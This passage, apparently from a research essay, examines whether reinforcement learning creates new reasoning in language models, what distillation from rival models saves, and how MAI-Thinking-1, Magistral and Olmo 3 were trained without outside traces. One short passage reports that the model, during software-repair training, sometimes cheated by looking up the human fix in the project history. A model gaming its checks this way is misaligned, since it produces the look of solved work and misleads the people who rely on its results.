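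They then used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, to test whether the trained model's reasoning was unusual for the base model. The trained model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own most typical answers. This test covered only two AIME problems, but in a broader comparison, the base model could also solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model could.

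Some of the base model's successful attempts at the hardest AIME problems were long and included the kind of rechecking R1-Zero became famous for. Yue and colleagues also cite several earlier studies, including a pilot study by Liu and colleagues, that suggest such reflection comes from the base model. R1-Zero's "aha moment" is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning produced anything new. DeepSeek gives a similar explanation, saying that V3-Base was trained on a lot of mathematical and programming text, could already produce plausible solutions, and needed reinforcement learning to pick out the good ones.

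However, "already in the base model" can mean very little. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so with an astronomical number of attempts it would write a correct solution to almost any problem. Yue and colleagues accept this and base their argument on realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. But for someone who can't tell which attempt is right, a model that reaches a solution in half its attempts is far more useful than one that reaches it once in 1,000, whether or not the ability counts as new.

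Their experiments were also much smaller in scale than R1-Zero. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of V3-Base's total, and they left open whether much more reinforcement learning could eventually take a model beyond what its base can do.

### Problems the base model never solved

The fall in pass@256 may have more to do with how labs train than with what reinforcement learning can do. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the formula for pass@k. A small increase in the success rate $p$ raises pass@k in proportion to

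$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

The rate at which pass@256 rises with $p$, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is 256 when $p$ is zero and practically nothing when $p$ is one in eight. Once a model has solved a problem on one of eight attempts, further training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256. It can still do harm, because the model concentrates on the solutions it already produces most often and drops others that might have worked on other problems.

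Most of ordinary training goes to such problems. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems, the share of training spent on problems it solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, accuracy on two difficult tests barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The base model scored 79.7% on pass@256, so about half of the total drop in pass@256 came after accuracy had stopped improving.

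They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model could no longer solve a larger number of other problems, so the average didn't show the gain. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests.

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing when all its attempts fail. Chen and colleagues instead gave every wrong attempt a negative reward, which makes the sampled mistakes less likely and leaves more probability for everything else, including solutions the model has not yet tried. A full method built on this idea raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%.

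This is weak evidence for such a large claim. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so ten points is three problems, and some correct answers in 256 attempts could be lucky guesses. On the other three tests, the method scored within half a point of the base model. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 in a row about 77% of the time. The experiment is better evidence that reinforcement learning can make very rare successes common than that it can produce solutions the base model could never find.

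*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly locates the damage in problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Its remedy preserves those rare solutions but, according to the paper, doesn't find any that the base model lacked.

Longer training seems to add some reasoning ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the early improvement was in formatting, such as putting the answer in the place the checker reads. But when training continued for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, counting correct answers in any format. The paper calls this a modest but real gain in reasoning.

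One way to reconcile these findings is to consider how accuracy on each step affects long solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 60% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so a test with 256 attempts will almost certainly show a failure. If training on easier problems raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time. It can then solve a problem it almost always failed before, without having learned any new kind of step.

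Researchers who study the models' internals don't agree either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features associated with reasoning that were absent early in training and significant by the end, and interpreted them as behaviour built from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed a model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Both results can be true, since a model could gain a few new reasoning behaviours while still representing arithmetic errors the same way.

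The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability on problems the base model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems near the edge of its ability. This view fits the evidence better than either extreme.

### Why Qwen improved and Llama stalled

If reinforcement learning builds on what a base model can already do, base models of the same size should respond differently to the same training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compared Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

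Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate from around step 30.

Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to four habits:

- checking intermediate results
- backtracking, which means dropping an approach that isn't working
- splitting a problem into smaller goals
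- working backwards from the target

Qwen already showed all four habits more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the small Llama model but still rarely backtracked, so size alone didn't produce the habits. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the model sometimes uses it in a successful attempt.

To test this, the team fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that displayed the habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or beat Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the habits. Llama reached only about 30% to 35% when the examples' reasoning section was empty or filled with placeholder text to the same length, which suggests that the gain came from the habits rather than from longer output.

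Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those examples, but the team also got a similar result without a frontier model's help. They used the open model Qwen-2.5-32B to pick out mathematical web pages that showed the four habits and rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. After further pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of this text, a tiny amount for pre-training, Llama again improved about as much as Qwen. Text rewritten the same way from pages without the habits helped little.

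The habits are uncommon even in mathematical web pages, so a base model's training data may contain few examples unless its developer looks for them. A lab that knows what to look for can find examples in human writing and prepare the text with an ordinary model of its own. However, Countdown is a narrow game, and Gandhi and colleagues expect different habits to help with other tasks.

### When random rewards work

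Some Qwen models improve even when the reward doesn't favor correct answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) credits Shao and colleagues with first showing, in 2025, that Qwen2.5-Math could make substantial gains under random or incorrect rewards. Random rewards are assigned by chance, while incorrect rewards go to wrong answers instead of right ones. Neither can teach a model which solutions are correct, so any improvement must come from something it could already do.

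The model may have already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this sort to contaminated data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* describes training that switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports using training data that isn't among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and instead finds that random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its choices. GRPO's clip, which limits how far one update can move the model, contributes to this. Both explanations could hold, in different experiments.

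These results are a reason for caution about the whole dispute, because much of its evidence comes from Qwen models. Chen and colleagues ran all their main experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Yue and colleagues mostly used Qwen2.5 models, though they included a Llama model. If almost any training brings out skills that Qwen2.5-Math already has, a study of that model will tend to find that reinforcement learning does the same.

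The same doubt applies less to R1-Zero, because its rewards came from real checks and it did well on a contest held after its data ended. Experiments with random rewards show that some gains are possible without correct feedback, but they don't establish that R1-Zero improved this way.

### A ceiling or a dependence

Contamination exposed R1-Zero to OpenAI's outputs only through existing web pages, which DeepSeek can keep using whatever OpenAI does next. The Qwen2-Math experiment also suggests that a follower doesn't need traces from a reasoning model to get started on reasoning.

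A limit set by the base model would be more serious, but it would come from the follower's own pre-training rather than from a lack of access to a rival's model. Leading labs would face the same limit. To raise it, a lab has to pre-train a stronger base model, which takes better data and more computing power. A shortage of chips would therefore hold a follower back more than losing access to a rival's model would. DeepSeek expects that going beyond human intelligence may take "more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning".

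A lab can avoid this cost by training on another developer's outputs. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. Unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning, it beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed, so training on a stronger model's traces had widened the range of problems it could solve. But R1 was DeepSeek's own model, so a lab can improve its small models this way without outside help. It needs a rival's traces only if it wants to improve its largest model beyond what its own pre-training and reinforcement learning can achieve.

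## Has a lab built a reasoning model without outside traces?

Microsoft has come closest with MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that its in-house lab, Microsoft AI, introduced in June 2026. The lab trained it from scratch without distilling from another developer's model. DeepSeek had kept example traces out of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, but the base model's training data still contained a lot of chatbot text. Microsoft tried to exclude both. *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report of more than 100 pages, gives enough detail to test much of Microsoft's claim.

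Microsoft AI's guiding principle in *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* is that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". The company concedes that imitation is faster, but argues that a model trained to imitate another is tied to that model's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. It also has a commercial motive, since it is selling the model to businesses that want to know where the training data came from.

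### Keeping AI text out of pre-training

MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft pre-trained the base model on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, papers and news, then mid-trained it on another 3.55 trillion. The company chose not to use any text generated by language models at either stage.

The Olmo team had added traces from OpenAI's models during mid-training. At that stage, Microsoft instead reused its pre-training data in different proportions, with 55% code and 35% mathematics and science. It also filtered its collection of PDFs for technically correct documents with at least a moderate depth of reasoning. The base model was therefore trained on a good deal of careful reasoning written by people, much as the small Llama model in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment was before its reinforcement learning.

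Microsoft scored its web crawl with its own model for detecting AI-written text, and staff then looked by hand for sites with a lot of such text and removed them. A chatbot's answer on an otherwise human forum would probably have survived, because the filter removed whole sites rather than single pages. Microsoft doesn't report the detector's error rate or how much it removed. It also used no ready-made training datasets and blocked Hugging Face, the website where researchers share models and data, including many collections of reasoning traces.

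The case is weaker for code, which makes up 54.6% of the pre-training mix and comes mostly from public GitHub repositories, up to June 2025. Microsoft lists filters for build outputs and other automatically generated files, but none for code written by a chatbot. Programmers had been using AI assistants for years by June 2025, so the base model must have trained on some AI-written code.

### The first climb

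Microsoft's base model had no planned exposure to reasoning traces, so the team used R1-Zero's prompt template to start the long run of reinforcement learning that Microsoft calls a climb. The team had more than five million questions with answers, taken from textbooks, papers, forums and competitions, and 160,000 programming tasks with test cases.

Training on each problem went as follows:

1. The model made 16 attempts. If fewer than 5% or more than 80% were correct, the software dropped the problem for the time being.
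2. Otherwise the model made a full group of 128 attempts.
3. The software kept the group only if between 10% and 80% of the attempts were correct.
4. A modified version of GRPO compared the attempts with one another and updated the model.

A problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts has about a 15% chance of passing the first filter. The model would then need to solve it at least 13 times in 128 attempts, which would practically never happen. Microsoft therefore relied on having so many problems that some were always within the model's reach, rather than on lucky successes with hard ones. As the model improved, harder problems came into use. This large stock of problems at every level of difficulty partly replaced the example traces that other labs use.

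The team first limited attempts to 8,000 tokens, because long attempts take a lot of compute to generate and rarely help a weak model. It then doubled the limit in steps to 128,000. Until the last step, the team also penalized long answers, more strongly on problems that the model usually solved.

Keeping the run stable was the main difficulty. During reinforcement learning, a model can settle on a few ways of answering and stop exploring, or its choices can become erratic. The upper limit of GRPO's clip affects this by controlling how quickly unlikely tokens can become more likely. Microsoft's software adjusted that limit after every step, raising it when the model's choices became too predictable and lowering it when they became too varied.

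Bouchard (2026), in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?*, counts this machinery as part of the extra work of training without another model's traces. Without traces to copy, the model's early attempts are worse, the rewards are noisier, and the run has more chances to collapse before its scores improve.

The model's reasoning changed as it improved. One AIME problem asks for the sum of three values of a constant. A weaker version of the model guessed values from numbers in the question and answered 704. A stronger version derived four candidates, checked each, rejected the one that broke a condition in the problem, and got the right answer, 240. On another problem, the stronger version reconsidered its argument by testing it on a one-by-one grid. Microsoft chose these examples, so they don't show how often the model reasoned this well.

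Microsoft separately trained the model to repair software. It started with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub and ended with 265,617 tasks that it could run and check automatically. In each task, the model worked on a copy of the project from before a human programmer's fix, and hidden tests checked whether its repair worked. The model sometimes cheated by searching the project's history for the human fix, so Microsoft deleted all history after the starting point.

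### Earlier runs as the teacher

Several early runs collapsed because small numerical differences built up between the software that generated attempts and the software that trained the model on them. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse often didn't help, because the model's parameters were already damaged.

The team's solution was self-distillation. It collected traces that the model had generated during reinforcement learning, fine-tuned a mid-trained model on them, and resumed reinforcement learning from there. About a million traces were enough for the new model to match the one that had generated them. The team used the same method whenever it had a better base model, so it didn't have to start reinforcement learning from scratch each time.

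A new base model in this position learns from a model that reasons better than it does, which is also what a rival's traces would offer. The traces cost almost nothing extra, because reinforcement learning had already produced far more than a million successful ones. Microsoft also tested which traces to use:

- Traces from late in a climb worked better than early ones, but a mixture from several late checkpoints worked better than traces from the last one alone.
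- Adding new problems helped more than adding traces for the same problems.
- Including attempts with wrong answers made little difference, which fits what Gandhi and colleagues found with Countdown.
- Using many more than a million traces risked narrowing the model's range of answers, leaving reinforcement learning less to work with.

To build MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft first trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for software and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on traces from all three and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning. The final model therefore learned much of its reasoning by imitating Microsoft's own models.

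Self-distillation can replace a stronger teacher only up to the level the lab has already reached. It can't help a lab build its first reasoning model, and it can't pass on a skill that none of the lab's models has. To go further, the lab needs more reinforcement learning or a better base model, whereas training on the outputs of a rival's stronger model might be faster.

### How good MAI-Thinking-1 is

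Microsoft AI compares the model with several others, using the scores their developers published. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder version of SWE-Bench with larger repairs in more programming languages, and HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. A dash means the developer gave no score.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
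| AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | – | – |
| AIME 2026 | 94.5 | – | – | 96.4 | – |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 84.9 | – | – | 92.7 | 95.2 |
| GPQA | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 90.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.7 | – | – | 89.6 | 93.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8 | – | 53.4 | 58.6 | 55.4 |

The AIME 2026 score is better evidence than the AIME 2025 score. Microsoft's web data run to September 2025, so they may include discussions of the 2025 contest. The web pages, PDFs and code were all collected before the 2026 contest, and only the books and journals are more recent.

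MAI-Thinking-1 is far better than the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which solved about 80% of AIME 2025 problems. But o1 had come out about twenty months earlier, and by June 2026 MAI-Thinking-1 was behind the leading models, especially in science and programming. In blind comparisons on everyday tasks, human raters preferred it to Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, but preferred Opus 4.6 to it by 52% to 43%.

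Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2.6, is one of the labs that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. K2.6 scored higher than Microsoft's model on every test in the table for which both have a score. Yet Microsoft's base model predicted unseen text slightly better than Kimi-K2-Base, an openly available model of about the same size, in all four of Microsoft's tests. If K2.6 was built on a similar base model, its advantage came mostly from later training, where a stronger model's traces would have helped.

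There are other possible reasons, though. Moonshot had been building reasoning models for longer, and the base model behind K2.6 may have been better than the one Microsoft tested. The comparison is compatible with a large benefit from distillation or none.

### Whose models prepared the problems?

Microsoft used language models throughout its data preparation, including some from other developers. A small Qwen model from Alibaba, a Chinese fast follower, converted web pages into numerical summaries of their meaning, which Microsoft used to remove duplicates and discard the worst 70% of ordinary English pages. A larger Qwen model graded pages about programming. Microsoft thus relied on Qwen models to choose its training text, but they didn't write any of it.

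Language models played a bigger role in preparing the problems for reinforcement learning. They found questions and answers in scanned documents, matched exercises to answer keys and sorted problems by topic. They also rewrote proofs and multiple-choice questions, together about 44% of the problems, as questions whose answers a program could check.

Four models or groups of models, ranked by their AIME 2025 scores, then attempted each problem several times to measure its difficulty. If the strongest rarely reached the listed answer, another model compared the most common answer from the strongest with the listed one. Microsoft discarded the problem if that model judged the listed answer to be the wrong one.

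Microsoft doesn't name the models it used for extracting, solving and judging. It names OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the grader for its science and mathematics benchmarks, but those grades only measured the finished model. MAI-Thinking-1 was Microsoft's first in-house reasoning model, so the strongest solver at the start of the project probably came from another developer. Intermediate versions of Microsoft's own model could have replaced it later.

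Even if every solver was an outside model, very little of their reasoning could have reached MAI-Thinking-1, since their traces weren't training examples. The solvers contributed only a difficulty rating and a decision to keep or drop each problem. This filtering still had some value, because wrong answers in the training set would have rewarded bad reasoning.

Outside judges could have had more influence on the model's manner. In the helpfulness and safety climb, language models graded style, honesty and instruction-following, alongside a reward model that Microsoft trained on human ratings. Some prompts in that climb came from logs of Microsoft's Copilot, which has long run on OpenAI's models, and from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Any prompt taken from the middle of a conversation would contain another model's replies. MAI-Thinking-1 received those replies as context but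 was not trained to reproduce them.

Language models also wrote roughly 130,000 tool-use practice tasks set in simulated businesses and services. Bouchard therefore calls Microsoft's claim narrower than "no synthetic data". The claim covers pre-training text and traces from other developers' models, but it doesn't establish that Microsoft could have built the model without any outside model.

### Traces on the open web

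A filter is unlikely to have caught every reasoning trace. People have posted traces widely online since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Microsoft's web data extends eight months past that release. Microsoft AI says that GitHub holds many copies of nearly every public benchmark, typically with solutions and model outputs, and admits that its methods for removing leaked test questions are imperfect.

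It is uncertain how much a few leftover traces would matter. Gandhi and colleagues needed only 8.3 million tokens of suitable text to prepare a small model for reinforcement learning, but they trained on it in a concentrated dose at the end. The same amount spread through Microsoft's pre-training data would be about one token in 3.6 million and would probably have much less effect.

R1-Zero's base model was trained on many chatbot answers but no reasoning traces, so leftover traces can't explain its success. The training data for the base model of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 may have included a few traces but, outside its code, should have contained far fewer chatbot answers than R1-Zero's, so those answers are a poor explanation for MAI-Thinking-1's success. Together, the two results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning works only on a base model already trained on a rival's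 outputs.

### Microsoft's advantages

Microsoft is unusual among followers in how much computing power it used. It pre-trained the base model on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in about three weeks. Its largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 of the newer GB300 chips, 4,096 of them just to generate attempts. R1-Zero's run used 512 older chips.

The final training run was less extreme than these numbers suggest. Pre-training and mid-training took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly twice as many as DeepSeek-V3-Base, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. But Microsoft also trained several thousand small models to choose its data mix, and went through five major versions of the base model's design. A lab with few chips would have had to make many of those choices with less evidence.

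Microsoft's engineers also had years of experience with frontier models. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* reports that the company had long built its products on OpenAI's models, had distilled GPT-4 and GPT-5 to make its small Phi models, and had released a fine-tuned version of R1. Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their partnership only in April 2026, two months before MAI-Thinking-1 appeared, and the new model still uses OpenAI's scheme for dividing text into tokens. The engineers could also draw on methods that DeepSeek and others had published.

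The case is therefore good evidence that a lab can train a strong reasoning model without another developer's traces. It is weaker evidence about how quickly a lab could do so if it had less money or had never been able to study a leading lab's model.

### Magistral

The French company Mistral had done something similar a year earlier with its first reasoning model, Magistral Medium. *Magistral* (2025) explains that Mistral applied reinforcement learning alone to Mistral Medium 3, without any traces from earlier reasoning models. The score on AIME 2024 rose by nearly 50 percentage points. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem brought the score to 90%.

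Magistral shows how a lab can prepare training problems without a stronger outside model. Mistral started with about 700,000 mathematics problems and discarded those that were incomplete or that a program couldn't check, which left 501,000. An older chat model, Mistral Large 2, then attempted each problem 16 times, and Mistral dropped the problems that the model never solved or solved too easily.

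But Mistral Large 2 was a poor gauge of difficulty, and relying on it would have excluded many hard problems as impossible. The team therefore used the surviving problems to train a 24-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, solely to grade difficulty. They ran this stronger model on the whole original set and removed problems that were too easy or still unsolved, along with those where most of the model's attempts agreed on an answer different from the listed one. Only 38,000 problems remained.

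Microsoft used its unnamed solvers for the same purpose. Mistral's version needed an extra training run, but each stage used a model the company already had or could train from the previous stage.

Mistral also used self-distillation. It trained its smaller model, Magistral Small, first on traces from Magistral Medium and then with reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, Mistral fine-tuned a model on R1's traces and then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model matched R1, but Mistral did not use this work in Magistral Medium.

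The starting model is the weakness in this case. Mistral Medium 3 was already a capable chat model, and Mistral hasn't published the data it was trained on. That data could have included another developer's outputs before the reinforcement learning began, and the Magistral experiment would not reveal it.

### Olmo 3 RL-Zero

The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 RL-Zero models are much weaker, but outsiders can check what went into them. Ettinger and colleagues point out that most studies of reinforcement learning start from models whose pre-training data are secret, so nobody can tell how much of a gain comes from data the model had already seen. They trained separate versions of the Olmo 3 base model on mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, plus one on a mixture of all four. They also released the training problems, after removing any that overlapped with the pre-training or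 mid-training data.

Olmo 3's openness has already let other researchers check a method for detecting contamination, which is when a model has trained on test problems. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 because its developers had disclosed training on part of MATH, a set of competition problems. The method cuts off a model's reasoning and compares its answers on the suspect problems with its answers on a reference set. The 7-billion-parameter instruction-following version of Olmo 3 got 22.1% right on the MATH problems and 17.0% on the reference set, and the method flagged it as contaminated with over 99% confidence.

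*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined a 1% sample of the pre-training and mid-training text and all of the data used to turn the base model into the instruction-following version.

Outsiders could use the same kind of search to look for reasoning traces instead of test problems. MAI-Thinking-1 and Magistral appear to have been trained without outside traces, while RL-Zero's mid-training data includes OpenAI traces. However, RL-Zero is the only one of the three whose data outsiders can check for such traces.

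## How much does training on a stronger model's outputs save?

Microsoft's model is good evidence that a lab can do without a rival's traces, but we can't tell from it how much those traces would have saved. DeepSeek tested this more directly by using two methods to teach the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, to reason.

In the first, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. In the second, it fine-tuned the base model on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1 and did no reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the scores below, including scores for smaller Qwen models fine-tuned on the same examples. The last row shows DeepSeek's own large base model after fine-tuning on those examples.

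| Base model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | the 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | the 800,000 examples | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | the 800,000 examples | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
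| Qwen, 1.5 billion | the 800,000 examples | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion | the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | – | 71.2 | 64.6 |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored about 26 points higher on AIME and 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench. The difference on MATH was under three points, but both models solved nearly all of those problems, which left little room for a larger one. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each AIME problem raised the distilled model's score to 83.3% and the other model's to 60.0%, still a gap of about 23 points.

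DeepSeek seems to have done the reinforcement learning competently, since the resulting model scored within three points of QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size, on all four tests.

The distilled 14-billion-parameter model beat the reinforcement-learning model on every test, despite having less than half as many parameters. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat the reinforcement-learning model in mathematics but not in science or programming. The 7-billion-parameter model had an advantage in mathematics because DeepSeek built it on a version of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in the subject.

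Distillation also took much less work. At 512 attempts per step, the reinforcement learning run had to generate more than five million attempts, while the distilled model was trained on 800,000 finished examples, going over them two or three times.

### What the comparison leaves out

Distillation is very cheap for a lab that already has a teacher model or can query another lab's, but a lab with neither has to pay for the whole process of making one. DeepSeek puts R1's training after the base model, including R1-Zero, at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Generating the fine-tuning examples took only 5,000 of those GPU-hours. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million tokens, a follower would pay about $100,000 for them.

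DeepSeek also trained the distilled models only by imitation, leaving out reinforcement learning to show what distillation could do by itself. It expected that adding reinforcement learning would improve the models substantially. Followers can use both methods, so the more useful question for them is how much distillation adds to reinforcement learning.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with distillation on several families of small open models in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They used the same questions for both methods and averaged the results over three sets of mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to competition level. Reinforcement learning beat distillation for almost every base model, the opposite of what DeepSeek found. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best, though they only had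 the resources to test the combination on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

Differences between the teachers probably explain the reversal. In nearly all of these experiments, the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning as the students, so its traces could contain little that a student wouldn't learn through its own training. R1's traces came from a far larger model after a much longer training run. If so, distillation saves a follower more the further ahead the leader is, and little when the two are nearly level.

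Javaheri and colleagues also measured pass@k. Reinforcement learning did more for accuracy on a single attempt, while distillation did more to increase the share of problems that a model could solve at least once in many attempts. Their explanation starts from what each method penalises. In distillation, the loss on a teacher's answer $y$ is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the student gives to that answer. The loss becomes very large when the student considers the teacher's answer nearly impossible, so training pushes the student to give some probability to everything the teacher does. The student can then reach more solutions, but it also makes more mistakes. Reinforcement learning concentrates the probability on whichever solutions earn rewards. Doing distillation first gives it more solutions to choose from.

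### From test scores to computing power

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay used DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models to estimate how much pre-training compute distillation saves in reaching a given score. The estimated saving was several-fold on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH.

Such a large difference between two tests suggests that neither figure measures general ability well. For example, the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH, well above GPT-4o's 74.6%, but only 33.8% on GPQA, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%. On LiveCodeBench, it got about half GPT-4o's score. The examples from R1 evidently taught it how to work through a mathematics problem, but they couldn't give it the scientific knowledge that larger models pick up in pre-training.

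Epoch AI therefore looked for cases where a distilled model did well across many tests. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of the Olmo team's method, so it could account for at most a sixfold saving. In the other case, OpenAI's "mini" models run fast enough that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

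From this, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad abilities by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. If a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, and distillation makes the follower's compute four times as effective, the leader still has 2.5 times as much effective compute.

Epoch AI calls its own evidence "shoddy". The cases are hard to combine because one measures training data and another the number of parameters, and neither converts easily into compute. OpenAI was also distilling its own models, with full access to their traces and probabilities, which a rival doesn't have. The mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall, so a vote on everyday conversations may overstate their overall ability.

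The estimate also depends on the student's size. Scores in the table fall as the Qwen models shrink, slightly from 32 billion parameters to 14 billion and then steeply. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. This limit matters more to someone building a cheap model than to a follower building its largest one.

Training on a stronger model's outputs may save followers less as they get more compute of their own. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, summarised a study of how distillation scales in pre-training, where the student learns to match a teacher's predictions. Distillation worked better with a modest amount of training text, but ordinary training on the text itself always overtook it given enough text or compute. Training on reasoning traces may not follow the same pattern.

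Distillation may not reduce the cost of research either. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared three AI companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), and found that final training runs took a minority of each company's research compute. Most of the rest goes to experiments and unreleased models. A company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments and so use a larger share of its compute for the final run. MiniMax did use a larger share, but Z.ai didn't, and three companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

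### What a rival's model can't supply

DeepSeek trained its distilled models on R1's complete reasoning traces. A follower that queries a leading American model usually gets a final answer and at most a summary of the reasoning, so it lacks much of the text that made R1's outputs so useful for training. Final answers that contain a full proof or program are still good training examples, and a developer can't shorten them without frustrating paying customers.

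The lack of token probabilities is a more definite obstacle, since it rules out the most efficient kind of distillation. In on-policy distillation, as *Learning to Foresee* (2026) defines it, the student writes its own attempt and training then moves its probabilities closer to the teacher's on that same text. It minimises the average, over the student's attempts, of

$$\sum_t \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t) - \log \pi^*(y_t)\big)$$

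where $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ and $\pi^*(y_t)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $y_t$, given everything before it. Suppose the student wrote a token that it considered 80% likely and the teacher considers 10% likely. That token adds log(0.8/0.1), about 2.1, to the total, so training will discourage it. A token that the student considered 20% likely and the teacher considers 80% likely adds about −1.4, and training will encourage it.

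The student thus gets a correction at every token, and an attempt may run to thousands of tokens. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, it gets at most one bit for the entire attempt. The extra feedback can save compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites results from Alibaba's Qwen3 models in which on-policy distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920. As with R1, these figures leave out the GPU-hours used for the teacher.

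That is nearly a tenfold saving, but it's mainly available to a lab that can run the teacher model on its own. To use a teacher through a commercial interface, the lab would need the interface to accept the student's attempt and return the teacher's probability for every token in it. A follower can run its own models as teachers, or any model whose parameters are public. According to the same guide, on-policy self-distillation, a version in which the model in effect acts as its own teacher, matched GRPO in seven to ten times fewer training steps.

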